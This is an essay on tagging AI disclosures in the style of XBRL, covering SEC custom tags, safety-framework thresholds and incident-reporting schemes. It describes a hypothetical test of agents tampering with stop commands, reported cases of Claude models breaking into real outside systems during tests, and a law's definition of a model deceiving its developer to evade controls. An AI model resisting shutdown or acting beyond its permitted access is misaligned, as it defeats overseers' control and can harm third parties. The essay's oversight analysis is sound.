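The SEC's staff sometimes send a company a comment letter with questions about its filing. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (December 2025) studied the annual reports of US companies and found that those with excessive numbers of custom tags were more likely to receive these letters. Companies with weak internal controls created more custom tags. After receiving a letter, companies reduced the proportion of custom tags in their filings. Custom tags that had been through an SEC review made the reports more informative for investors.

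The last finding is the most useful for a designer. It suggests that a review can leave behind custom tags that are worth having, so getting rid of them all would not be the best outcome.

The drop in custom tags after an SEC letter is weaker evidence than it seems that the letter caused it. Suppose a company normally creates 20% of its own tags, but a merger pushes the rate to 35% one year and the SEC writes to it. The rate would probably have fallen the next year without the letter. Isolating the letter's effect would require a comparison with similar companies that had equally unusual rates but received no letter. The letters may also have dealt mainly with other problems, since a company with weak controls gives the SEC many things to ask about.

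The questions can be simple. The SEC's *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Their XBRL Disclosures* asks a company that used a custom tag in its income statement why the current standard tag doesn't apply. It also asks why a company tagged the same line differently from one period to the next, a switch that would be most suspicious in a bad quarter.

### How Europe links custom tags to standard ones

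European companies can also invent tags, but they must link most of the ones in their main statements to the standard taxonomy, a practice called anchoring. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was the first regulator to require it, according to draft guidance from XBRL International.

The basic rule is to anchor a custom tag to the standard tag with the closest wider meaning. Suppose an airline reports "Flight equipment", which has no standard tag. It anchors its custom tag to "Property, plant and equipment". "Non-current assets" would also cover flight equipment but is broader than necessary. "Other property, plant and equipment" would not cover it, because that tag's definition excludes anything the company reports separately, as the airline does with flight equipment.

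If a custom tag combines several standard ones, the company must also point to those narrower tags. For "Share capital and share premium", the wider anchor is the equity belonging to the parent company's owners, and the narrower ones are "Issued capital" and "Share premium".

Narrower anchors let software compare companies that report at different levels of detail. If one company reports €500 million of issued capital and share premium combined, and another reports €100 million of issued capital and €300 million of share premium, software can follow the anchors, add up the second company's figures and compare €500 million with €400 million. It can't split the first company's €500 million, because the anchors don't give the amount of each part. Under the European rule, Exxon would have had to connect its line to the standard tags for revenue and other income, if those were its parts. A search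 for revenue could then have returned Exxon's line with a warning that it included something else.

The European rule doesn't require companies to anchor subtotals, because software can work out where those belong from the arithmetic. It also doesn't require them to anchor detailed tags that they choose to add in the notes. This reduces the work, but the notes are where US filings have the most trouble with custom tags, so a scheme that copied the rule exactly would miss much of the problem.

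Choosing an anchor takes judgement and an understanding of the accounts, and a company can get it wrong. In one example from the guidance, a company reports "External purchases". Anchoring this to "Cost of sales", an obvious choice, is wrong if the income statement groups expenses by type, such as wages and materials, instead of by purpose.

Anchoring also helps the taxonomy's maintainers. XBRL International's *Enhancing Comparability with Anchoring* (2024) describes a study of 3,100 European reports from 2021, in which companies had anchored over 900 custom tags to "Equity". Grouping those tags by similar wording showed that several companies had created a tag for "hybrid capital", which makes it a candidate for a standard tag. The maintainers have to reject candidates that duplicate existing tags or conflict with the accounting rules. The method works less well for cash flows, where the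 usual anchors are so general that very different items share them.

### Rules for new fields in AI documents

AI developers would need custom fields constantly, because new tests appear every month. The operator of a tagging scheme could let them create one at any time, on these conditions:

1. The developer links the new field to the nearest standard field with a wider meaning, and to any narrower ones that it combines. This applies to the whole document, including appendices.
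2. It gives a reason, in a sentence or two, why the nearest standard field doesn't fit. "We call it something else" is not a reason.
3. It enters the field in a public register, with a definition, a unit, and whether a higher number is better. Other developers can then use the same field.
4. The operator decides by a fixed date whether to make the field standard, and publishes its reasons. It could allow six months from registration, or 60 days from when a third unrelated developer starts using the field or a close equivalent, whichever comes first.
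5. A custom field never replaces a standard one. If a standard field applies, the developer fills it in as well, or marks it as not tested or withheld.

The fifth rule does the most to prevent firms from hiding bad results. Accounting rules require Exxon to report its revenue whatever tag it uses, but an AI developer can usually choose which tests to report. It could drop a public test on which its model did badly and report a flattering test of its own in a new field. Software would find nothing wrong with the new field, but a comparison with earlier disclosures would show that the old result is missing.

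Writing reasons would be tedious for a company with 69 custom tags, but a model card with 150 facts might have five or ten. The operator should read some of the reasons, or developers will soon paste in the same sentence every time.

If the operator makes a field standard, developers should switch to it and relabel their older results, provided the meaning is unchanged. ParsePort's *Mapping with IFRS elements not available in the ESEF taxonomy*, a software company's help page, tells European filers to do something similar by using a newly adopted tag for last year's comparison figures as well as this year's. If the operator refuses a field, the developer could still report it, with a mark in the register that warns readers not to compare it across developers.

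I wouldn't cap the number of custom fields. A cap would mostly hurt developers that run unusual tests, and the SEC staff found that large companies with very high rates of custom tags generally had good reasons for them. The operator should publish the rate of custom fields by developer and by software supplier, and look into the outliers.

Better taxonomy design can also avoid some custom fields. Another guide from XBRL International advises taxonomy authors to provide for company-specific items, so that filers need to create fewer tags of their own. An AI taxonomy could include a general field for the result of a developer's own test, with separate entries for what the test measures, its version and its settings. A developer would then need a custom field only when it measures something new.

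### One laboratory's own safety test

Suppose a laboratory builds a test of whether its AI agents resist being stopped. It gives an agent 400 simulated office tasks and, partway through each, tells it that an operator is about to end the task. The agent fails if it tampers with the stop command. The laboratory's current model fails 12 times, and the draft model card reports an "Operator Respect Score" of 97%.

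The taxonomy might have standard fields for "Safety test result", "Rate of deceptive behaviour" and "Rate of unauthorised actions", but none for stop commands. "Safety test result" would be too wide, like "Non-current assets" for the airline. "Rate of deceptive behaviour" wouldn't fit either, because an agent can tamper openly. The nearest wider field would therefore be "Rate of unauthorised actions".

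That field counts failures, so a higher number is worse. The laboratory could keep its 97% if it stated that a higher score is better, but it would do better to report a failure rate of 12 ÷ 400 = 3% and call the field "Rate of tampering with stop commands", because the name "Operator Respect Score" sounds like praise and barely describes what was measured.

The register entry would look something like this:

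| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Field | Rate of tampering with stop commands |
| Nearest wider field | Rate of unauthorised actions |
| Reason for a new field | The standard field combines many kinds of action and can't show this one separately |
| Definition | Tasks in which the agent tampers with the stop command, divided by tasks run |
| Unit and direction | Per cent; higher is worse |
| Test version | 1.0, with 400 tasks |
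| Public material | The scoring rules and ten sample tasks |
| Decision due | Six months after registration |

The laboratory keeps the other 390 tasks private so they don't end up in the training data of future models. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check whether the tasks are any good.

The laboratory must also address the standard field. If it ran a public test of unauthorised actions and the model failed 9% of the time, the card must show the 9% next to the 3%. Otherwise a customer checking how often the agent oversteps its instructions would see only the lower failure rate.

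Now suppose that, before releasing its next model, the laboratory removes 100 test tasks that its staff consider unrealistic. The new model fails 5 of the remaining 300, so the reported failure rate falls from 3% to 1.7%. This drop comes entirely from changing the test. The new model is no better than the old one, which had 8 of its 12 failures on the removed tasks and failed only 4 of the remaining 300, or 1.3%.

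The laboratory may have had good reasons to remove those tasks. The register should still treat the revised test as version 2.0, just as HLE-Diamond needs its own tag. It should also require the laboratory to report the old model's result on the revised test. Software should not plot the 3% and the 1.7% as a single trend.

Suppose that by the decision date two other developers have registered similar fields, "Shutdown resistance" and "Interruption failures". All three fields link to the rate of unauthorised actions, so the operator finds them in the same group and reads the definitions. All three count tampering with a stop command, but one also counts an agent that argues with the operator before stopping, which is a different and much milder behaviour.

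The operator could reasonably adopt "Rate of tampering with stop commands" as a standard field, and ask the third developer to report tampering there and keep its custom field for arguing. Each result would still include the name and version of its test. A shared field would let a reader find all three results at once, but it wouldn't justify ranking the models by them, because one developer's 300 private tasks may be far easier than another's. Ranking them would require running the same tasks on all three.

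## Tagging promises written in prose: safety frameworks

Safety frameworks consist mostly of written promises rather than numbers like test results. XBRL can tag prose as well as figures, and in the last few years US companies have had to tag what they write about cybersecurity and insider trading. Those passages resemble an AI company's safety framework more than anything in an income statement does.

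### How XBRL labels text

Text tags can sit inside one another. In the notes to its accounts, a company wraps each note in one tag, puts smaller tags around the accounting policies and tables within it, and tags the individual amounts. An analyst can use the outer tag to retrieve every company's full note on leases, or the innermost tag to retrieve only this year's payments.

A yes-or-no tag, or flag, can become wrong when the sentence inside it changes, because the preparer has set it to output "true" whatever the words are. Suppose a company writes "We have a process for checking our suppliers" one year and "We no longer have a process for checking our suppliers" the next. If the preparer copies last year's tags, software will still extract "true".

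The SEC adopted the insider-trading rule in December 2022 and the cybersecurity rule in July 2023. The cybersecurity rule requires a company to describe in its annual report how it manages the risk of attacks and who oversees that work. One tag covers the passage on the board's oversight, and another identifies the committee responsible. Flags indicate whether the company hires outside experts and whether it has a process for risks from suppliers.

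Another flag follows the wording of the rule and is true if cyber risks either have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to. A company that hackers shut down for a month therefore gives the same answer as one that is only reasonably likely to be affected, and software can't tell them apart without reading the text.

The insider-trading rule produced one flag that is probably of little use and several useful fields. Each year a company tags whether it has adopted an insider-trading policy, and must explain why if it hasn't. Nearly every large company presumably has one, so the flag rarely distinguishes between them. Each quarter, the company also reports any director or officer who has set up an advance plan to trade its shares, tagging the person's name, the date they adopted the plan, its duration and the number of shares it covers. Directors and officers who want the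 legal protection of such a plan must generally wait at least 90 days before the first trade, so anyone can compare the tagged date with the trades they report later.

There is very little evidence on how accurate these tags are. The five rules behind the Data Quality Committee's largest error counts all concern financial figures, so those counts don't show how often flags are wrong. A useful study would have two people read the passages in a few hundred reports and fill in the flags themselves. If both gave the same answer and the company gave a different one, the company probably made an error. The flag may have no clear answer if the two readers disagreed, and for promises that might be a more common problem than company error.

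### What is in a safety framework

At least 12 AI companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most rely on conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". The dangerous capabilities that trigger these promises are mainly helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

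Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one of the more detailed safety frameworks. Version 3.4, in force since July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

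Anthropic wants a reasoned case for whether a model has crossed a threshold. It doesn't name the deciding tests in advance because it thinks the field is changing too fast. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers are creating anyway, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve. The board also approves changes to the policy, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a changelog.

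Other developers use different terms. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have "alert thresholds", and Amazon sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for capabilities that could significantly harm the public if misused. Setting off an alert isn't the same as crossing a capability threshold, so one tag shouldn't cover both. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that more testing would show it had crossed a threshold. A yes-or-no tag can't record that uncertainty.

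*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks hedged important decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider", and it was often unclear who had the final say.

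These scores predate the 2026 revisions and measure what the companies wrote rather than what they do. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so at least some of the vagueness is avoidable.

Developers also revise their frameworks often and describe the revisions poorly. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions and checked whether developers mentioned the changes in their accounts of each revision. The eight revisions that came with an account but no marked-up copy contained 392 material changes. Developers clearly identified 140, mentioned 134 only in general terms, and omitted 118.

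Across all 12 revisions that Zhu traced, about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of those changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one revision, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels but removed the numbers from its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The old wording gave "2x" the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example of a substantial speed-up, while the new one mentions only "historical rates".

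Language models did the first round of coding and all of the independent checks, and no second person coded the changes. The models' codes often differed on whether a developer had identified a change clearly or only in general terms, so the split between 140 and 134 is uncertain. The codes matched much better on which changes a developer had left out entirely, so the count of 118 is more reliable.

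### Seven fields for each threshold

A tagging scheme could leave all of this prose where it is and add a short record for each threshold:

| Field | What the developer enters | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A code for the threshold and for the policy version that defines it | Whether two statements are about the same threshold |
| Evidence required | A link to the wording, and any number in it | Whether the developer has published that kind of evidence |
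| Status | Not assessed, not met, can't rule out, or met | Whether the developer's documents agree with each other |
| Date | When the developer decided, and when it published the decision | How long the public waited to hear |
| Safeguard due | Each safeguard, its deadline and whether it is in place | Whether the developer did what it promised on time |
| Exception used | None, or the clause the developer relied on and who approved it | Whether the right people approved it |
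| Text changed | Unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved or new, with a link to both versions | Whether the developer moved the threshold before reporting on it |

The status and dates are close to ordinary data, so two careful people should usually enter the same values. "Evidence required" will often be a tagged passage with no number in it. This is acceptable because readers need the passage itself, and the absence of a number is also informative.

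The date needs two parts because a document can carry more than one date. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the last update, but the newest version listed there took effect on 8 July. A preparer with a single date field could confidently enter either one.

The "exception used" field would matter most when a developer goes ahead because its competitors are doing so. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would use the field to cite the comparison with other developers and to record approval by the board and the trustees. If that approval were missing, a reader could see that something was wrong without knowing whether the decision was wise.

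The last field deals with the unmentioned changes Zhu found. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, which show every edit. But it didn't publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0 in February 2026, and Zhu found that Anthropic's account of that revision left out 27 of 86 material changes entirely. Marked-up copies also don't show which edits matter, so the developer should label each changed commitment. Some developers will label a weakened commitment a clarification, but the old and new wording will appear next to the label.

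Version numbers aren't quite enough either. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label, and two of the changes were material. The version code should therefore include a fingerprint, a short string that software calculates from the file and that changes if the text does.

### The threshold that Anthropic expected to meet

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test of these fields because the company recently announced that it had met it. Anthropic can meet the threshold by having models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the usual rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

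"Double" means as much progress in one year as one would normally see in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that use it 3 times as efficiently, which is a 9-fold improvement. Two such years multiply to

9 × 9 = 81,

so double the rate means an 81-fold improvement in one year. Someone who simply doubled the 9 would get 18 and set the threshold far too low.

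Anthropic reached this wording in stages. It explained that a phrase in version 3.0 could have meant either that AI progress doubled or that researchers became twice as productive, which is a weaker condition. It fixed this ambiguity in April 2026. In July it decided that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The same facts could therefore have met the threshold under one version but not another, so the threshold field has to include the version.

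In the autumn Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks in a securities filing called an S-1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares the successive versions. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it amended the S-1 to announce that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

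If the only available tag were a flag called "Threshold met", the system card would be tagged "no" and the S-1, a day later, would be tagged "yes". Software would report either that Anthropic had crossed a dangerous threshold overnight or that one of the documents was wrong. A journalist who saw only the "yes" might well write that Anthropic had built a model that doubles the speed of AI research, which the company had not claimed.

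A second field, "Basis", would prevent this. Its values would be "observed", "expected" and "both". The rest of the confusion disappears if the record also names what it is about, just as every XBRL fact names an entity. The record for the S-1 would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| About | Anthropic's overall rate of progress |
| Threshold | Automated AI research, pace of progress; policy version 3.4 |
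| Status | Met |
| Basis | Expected |
| Date published | 10 November 2026 |
| Expected size and timing of the speed-up | Not given |
| Safeguards due | The company plans listed for this threshold; no deadlines in the policy |
| Text changed | Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and July 2026 |

The system card's record would have "Claude Mythos 5.2" in the first row and "Not met" in the third, and the two would no longer conflict. The SEC's flag for cyber risks that have affected a company, or are likely to, could use the same second field.

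Naming the subject also helps with models that a developer uses only in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should disclose the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of such models. A bare "yes" could easily refer to a model the public has never seen. It could also leave unclear whether other duties apply. For example, Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a model above this threshold, but a "yes" about the company's overall pace doesn't identify any model.

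The basis field would let readers check later whether the forecast was right. If Anthropic published a second record in, say, May 2027 marked "observed", readers could see that the forecast had come about six months earlier. If no such record appeared, they could ask why. Anthropic didn't give the size or timing of the speed-up it expected, or say which future models it had in mind, as Zinner pointed out, so for now nobody outside the company can hold it to anything more precise.

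Even with the basis, a status doesn't show how close a measurement is to the threshold. The evaluation group METR, which had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated that its figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. A flag would be the same for 1.97 as for 1.00, even though 1.97 is just short of the threshold of 2.00. Where a threshold has a number, the developer should give its estimate and a range next to the status, or mark them as withheld.

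The number still needs a definition. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported another METR estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. A preparer who recorded this as an observed doubling would be comparing different things, because the policy's test concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and one of its baselines is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

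The safeguards need the same care. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and in-house testers who are better at bypassing its safeguards than the outside testers it pays. The last of these appears to be complete, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" as completed on 6 October, ahead of its target of 1 January 2027.

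That goal was narrower than the policy's requirement, though. It covered filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic only had to match the outsiders. The policy covers Anthropic's deployment safeguards in general and requires the company to do better than the outsiders. Anthropic may have done that too, but a preparer should check before copying "complete" from one document to the other.

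On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Meeting the threshold 20 days earlier may have led to the pause, but the dates alone don't establish it. Readers wouldn't have to guess if developers linked each action to the threshold that prompted it, or entered "none" if no threshold did.

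### Box-ticking and frozen policies

Fixed fields could make safety frameworks worse. Developers might focus on completing the record instead of thinking about the risk, and a taxonomy might preserve today's immature ideas long after everyone should have dropped them.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) takes a looser approach to company reports, offering prompts, such as how a board learns about the risks of AI, and letting companies choose the form of their answers. Companies should disclose only material information, meaning information that could reasonably influence a reader's decision, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. Four thresholds with eight fields each make 32 entries, and in most months nearly all of them would be unchanged, so the operator should show readers the changes first.

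The insider-trading flag is a fair example of box-ticking, since almost every filer can tick it. A field listing the safeguards that are past their deadline would be better, because an honest developer that sets deadlines would sometimes have to report an overdue safeguard.

The history of Anthropic's policy gives some support to the worry about freezing. The 2023 version had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running on their own. In October 2024 the company decided that those capabilities didn't yet need stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. It later stopped listing specific controls for future levels of AI because doing so was too rigid, and in July 2026 it admitted that the research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A taxonomy that defined thresholds in 2023 would have been wrong within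 about a year.

The taxonomy shouldn't define developers' thresholds. Each developer can register its own as custom fields, link them to a broader standard field such as "AI that speeds up AI research", and revise them at any time. The standard part would cover only the record, including its status, basis and dates. Old versions would keep their codes, so a decision made under version 3.0 would stay linked to that version's wording.

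Free text can sit next to the fields and convey what a status field can't, as it already does in Anthropic's roadmap. Each archived goal has a status, a target date and dated updates, followed by the original wording and an explanation. Anthropic wrote that it had "moderate confidence" of meeting the testing goal, which it described as a research problem whose progress would be hard to predict.

The fields might also encourage vagueness, which is a harder problem. A developer with a precise threshold may have to tag it "met", while one that promises to act on "severe" risks can enter "not met" almost indefinitely. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, which is another reason to keep the wording loose. The scheme should therefore record vagueness explicitly, with "no number given" and "no deadline given" as standard values that software can count. When DeepMind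 removed "2x" from its threshold, the entry under "Evidence required" would have changed from a number to "no number given", however the announcement described the change.

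## Incident reports: classifying events so that counts mean something

A developer chooses when to update its safety framework, but incidents happen at any time and often go unnoticed until much later. People will still want to count them, and a regulator might ask whether AI agents took more unauthorised actions this year than last, or whether one developer's models cause more incidents than another's. Tagged reports can help answer these questions only if the people who fill them in mean the same thing by "incident".

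### Why incidents are harder to count than sales

A public company must file a quarterly report by a known date, so anyone can see when one is missing. If an AI developer files no incident reports for six months, it may have had no incidents, missed them, or chosen not to report them. A scheme could reduce this ambiguity by requiring a short statement every quarter of whether the developer found any incidents, how many logs it searched, and how it searched them.

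The known facts can also change after the first report. On 30 July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of model activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident.

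Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one per 47,000, while four in 481 million is one per 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because the search covered more transcripts, not because the models became safer. Most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they should be left out of the denominator, just as companies without leases should be left out of an error rate for leases.

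The numerator is uncertain too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's July announcement that the three incidents involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Someone could honestly report these events as three incidents or six.

The developer usually knows the most about what went wrong but also has the most to lose by describing it. The European Commission tells companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should help a little, though journalists and angry customers may still treat a report as an admission.

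Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, but there is a way to estimate it, which ecologists use to count fish. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year and journalists, working separately, find 30, of which 12 are also on the developers' list. The developers therefore caught 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of everything else, the true total is

40 ÷ 0.4 = 100.

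The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 42 or so on neither. This estimate is valid only if the lists are independent, and they probably aren't, because a developer is more likely to admit to something a journalist has already found. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With an overlap of 20, the same method gives a total of 60 instead of about 100.

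### What the schemes count

The most detailed public set of fields comes from the OECD. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 criteria from four existing systems and kept 29. Ten appear in at least three of those systems, and the other 19 fill gaps.

Only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory: the title, the description, supporting material, who is submitting the report, how the AI was involved, the severity, and the type of harm. The date and the name of the AI system are optional. That is understandable in a form that anyone can submit, since someone harmed by a chatbot may not know which model was behind it, but a developer should know. The framework lets authorities make more fields compulsory, and an authority that wants useful counts should start with the date and the system's name.

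The OECD classifies events that led to harm as incidents and events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. Its severity scale runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster.

The AI Incident Database accepts harms and near harms, and its editors review each submission. It also has two more detailed classifications, one with 70 criteria and one with 18.

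Europe has two separate schemes. Under one, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission issued draft guidance and a template for these reports with its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). According to AI CERTs, the template has fields for the system's identity, the timeline, the severity and the steps taken in response. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted a package of changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the package only a delay. The deadline for high-risk systems moved back by sixteen months, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, so few of these reports will be available to count before December 2027.

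The other European scheme covers the most capable general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a template for it on 4 November 2025. The template's fields follow the voluntary code of practice.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) has the narrowest definition. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
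2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law means risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single event.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| Scheme | What counts | Who reports | Main fields |
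|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm to people, rights, property, communities, the environment or critical infrastructure, and hazards that could lead to it | Anyone | 29, of which seven are compulsory |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms | Anyone, subject to the editors' review | Date, description, developer, deployer, people harmed |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death, other serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The provider, to a national authority | System, timeline, severity, response |
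| EU, general-purpose models | Broadly the same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The provider, to the EU's AI Office | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, cause, response |
| California | The four kinds of event above | The developer, to the state's emergency office; the public can also report | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |

The AI Incident Database could easily add hundreds of entries in a year when California receives no reports. A headline that AI incidents have doubled therefore means very little unless it names the scheme used to count them.

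Some events will also fall outside a scheme because another regulator already collects reports of them. A&O Shearman explains that European financial firms report major computer failures under a separate law, and must file an additional report under the AI Act only when the incident involves fundamental rights. The AI Act's figures would therefore include a bank's AI system wrongly refusing loans to one ethnic group, but not the same system crashing for a week.

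Companies can also report more than they have to. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a report the AI Act may not have required. A scheme should have a field for whether the developer considers a report compulsory, voluntary or uncertain. Without it, incident counts would make developers that report voluntarily look more accident-prone than those that report only what they must.

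*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, and treats how to handle near misses and how to mix compulsory and voluntary reports as basic design choices. Neither choice requires separate forms. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose standard components for compulsory reports and want them to inform voluntary reports and reports from the public too, which would make the three much easier to combine.

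### Would two people code the same event alike?

Two careful people can classify the same event differently even within one scheme. In the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One person might choose "direct cause" for the AI's part, another might choose "human error", and a third might choose both, which the OECD form allows.

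There seems to be very little published evidence on how often coders of AI incidents agree, which is awkward when people already draw charts from the data. Researchers in other fields usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. The correction can matter enormously. Suppose two coders each read the same 100 reports and decide whether each describes an incident or a hazard:

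| | Second coder: incident | Second coder: hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: incident | 82 | 8 |
| First coder: hazard | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 reports, which sounds good. But each coder chose "incident" 90% of the time, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82%.

Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11, which is very poor. If the coders had each split the reports evenly between incidents and hazards, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68, which many researchers would accept.

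Each coder in the example labeled ten reports as hazards, but only two reports got that label from both. An annual chart of hazards would look the same whichever coder's labels were used, even though a regulator studying hazards would read a mostly different set of reports.

Weighted kappa is better for a severity scale, because confusing a hazard with a serious hazard is a smaller mistake than confusing it with a disaster. Each year, the scheme's operator should have two people independently code a random sample, and publish the full table as well as kappa. Ideally, one coder would come from outside the operator's office, since colleagues who trained together may make the same mistakes.

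### What securities law does with sudden events

Public companies in the US already report sudden events to the SEC on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this system to AI.

Some events, such as a bankruptcy, require a filing automatically. Others require one only if they are material to a reasonable investor. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its size. A 10% chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $50 million, so it would normally matter more than a 50% chance of losing $1 million.

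The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K. A company that has a material cybersecurity incident must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The filing is due four business days after the company decides that the incident is material, not four days after it discovers the incident, but it must decide without unreasonable delay. If the company doesn't yet have some of the required information, it says so and amends the filing later.

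Companies found the materiality test hard to apply, and some filed under Item 1.05 before they had decided whether an attack was material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to put such reports under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. The request was sensible, but it means that counts of Item 1.05 filings from before and after it aren't comparable.

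Strauss and colleagues found a similar confusion about AI in 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Companies mostly used the voluntary category to report AI's effects on their business, and rarely mentioned risks or safety measures. Of the filings that a small language model could classify, about two-thirds (4,952) were positive, 1,367 were negative and 1,121 were neutral. The negative filings aren't a count of AI incidents, since a filing could be negative for many other reasons.

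One proposal would create a separate Form 8-K item for material AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or a sudden loss of access to another company's model. It also includes guidance with examples, an annual section on how the company manages AI, and machine-readable tags for the main elements. Warning signs, such as a jump in harmful outputs, would prompt the company to consider whether it must file. An earlier version of the proposal, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), pointed out that companies already monitor such figures internally.

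Strauss and colleagues think the cybersecurity rule has made reports more timely and comparable, though they don't give before-and-after figures. They also worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would escape any new rule because they were private companies. Anthropic has since gone public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), so it now has to file the form.

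The proposal relies on materiality, which is about what matters to investors. An AI system could ruin several people's lives without noticeably affecting a very large company's profits. A new item on Form 8-K would be useful to shareholders, but a public record of incidents needs a trigger based on harm to anyone.

### The false murder tip

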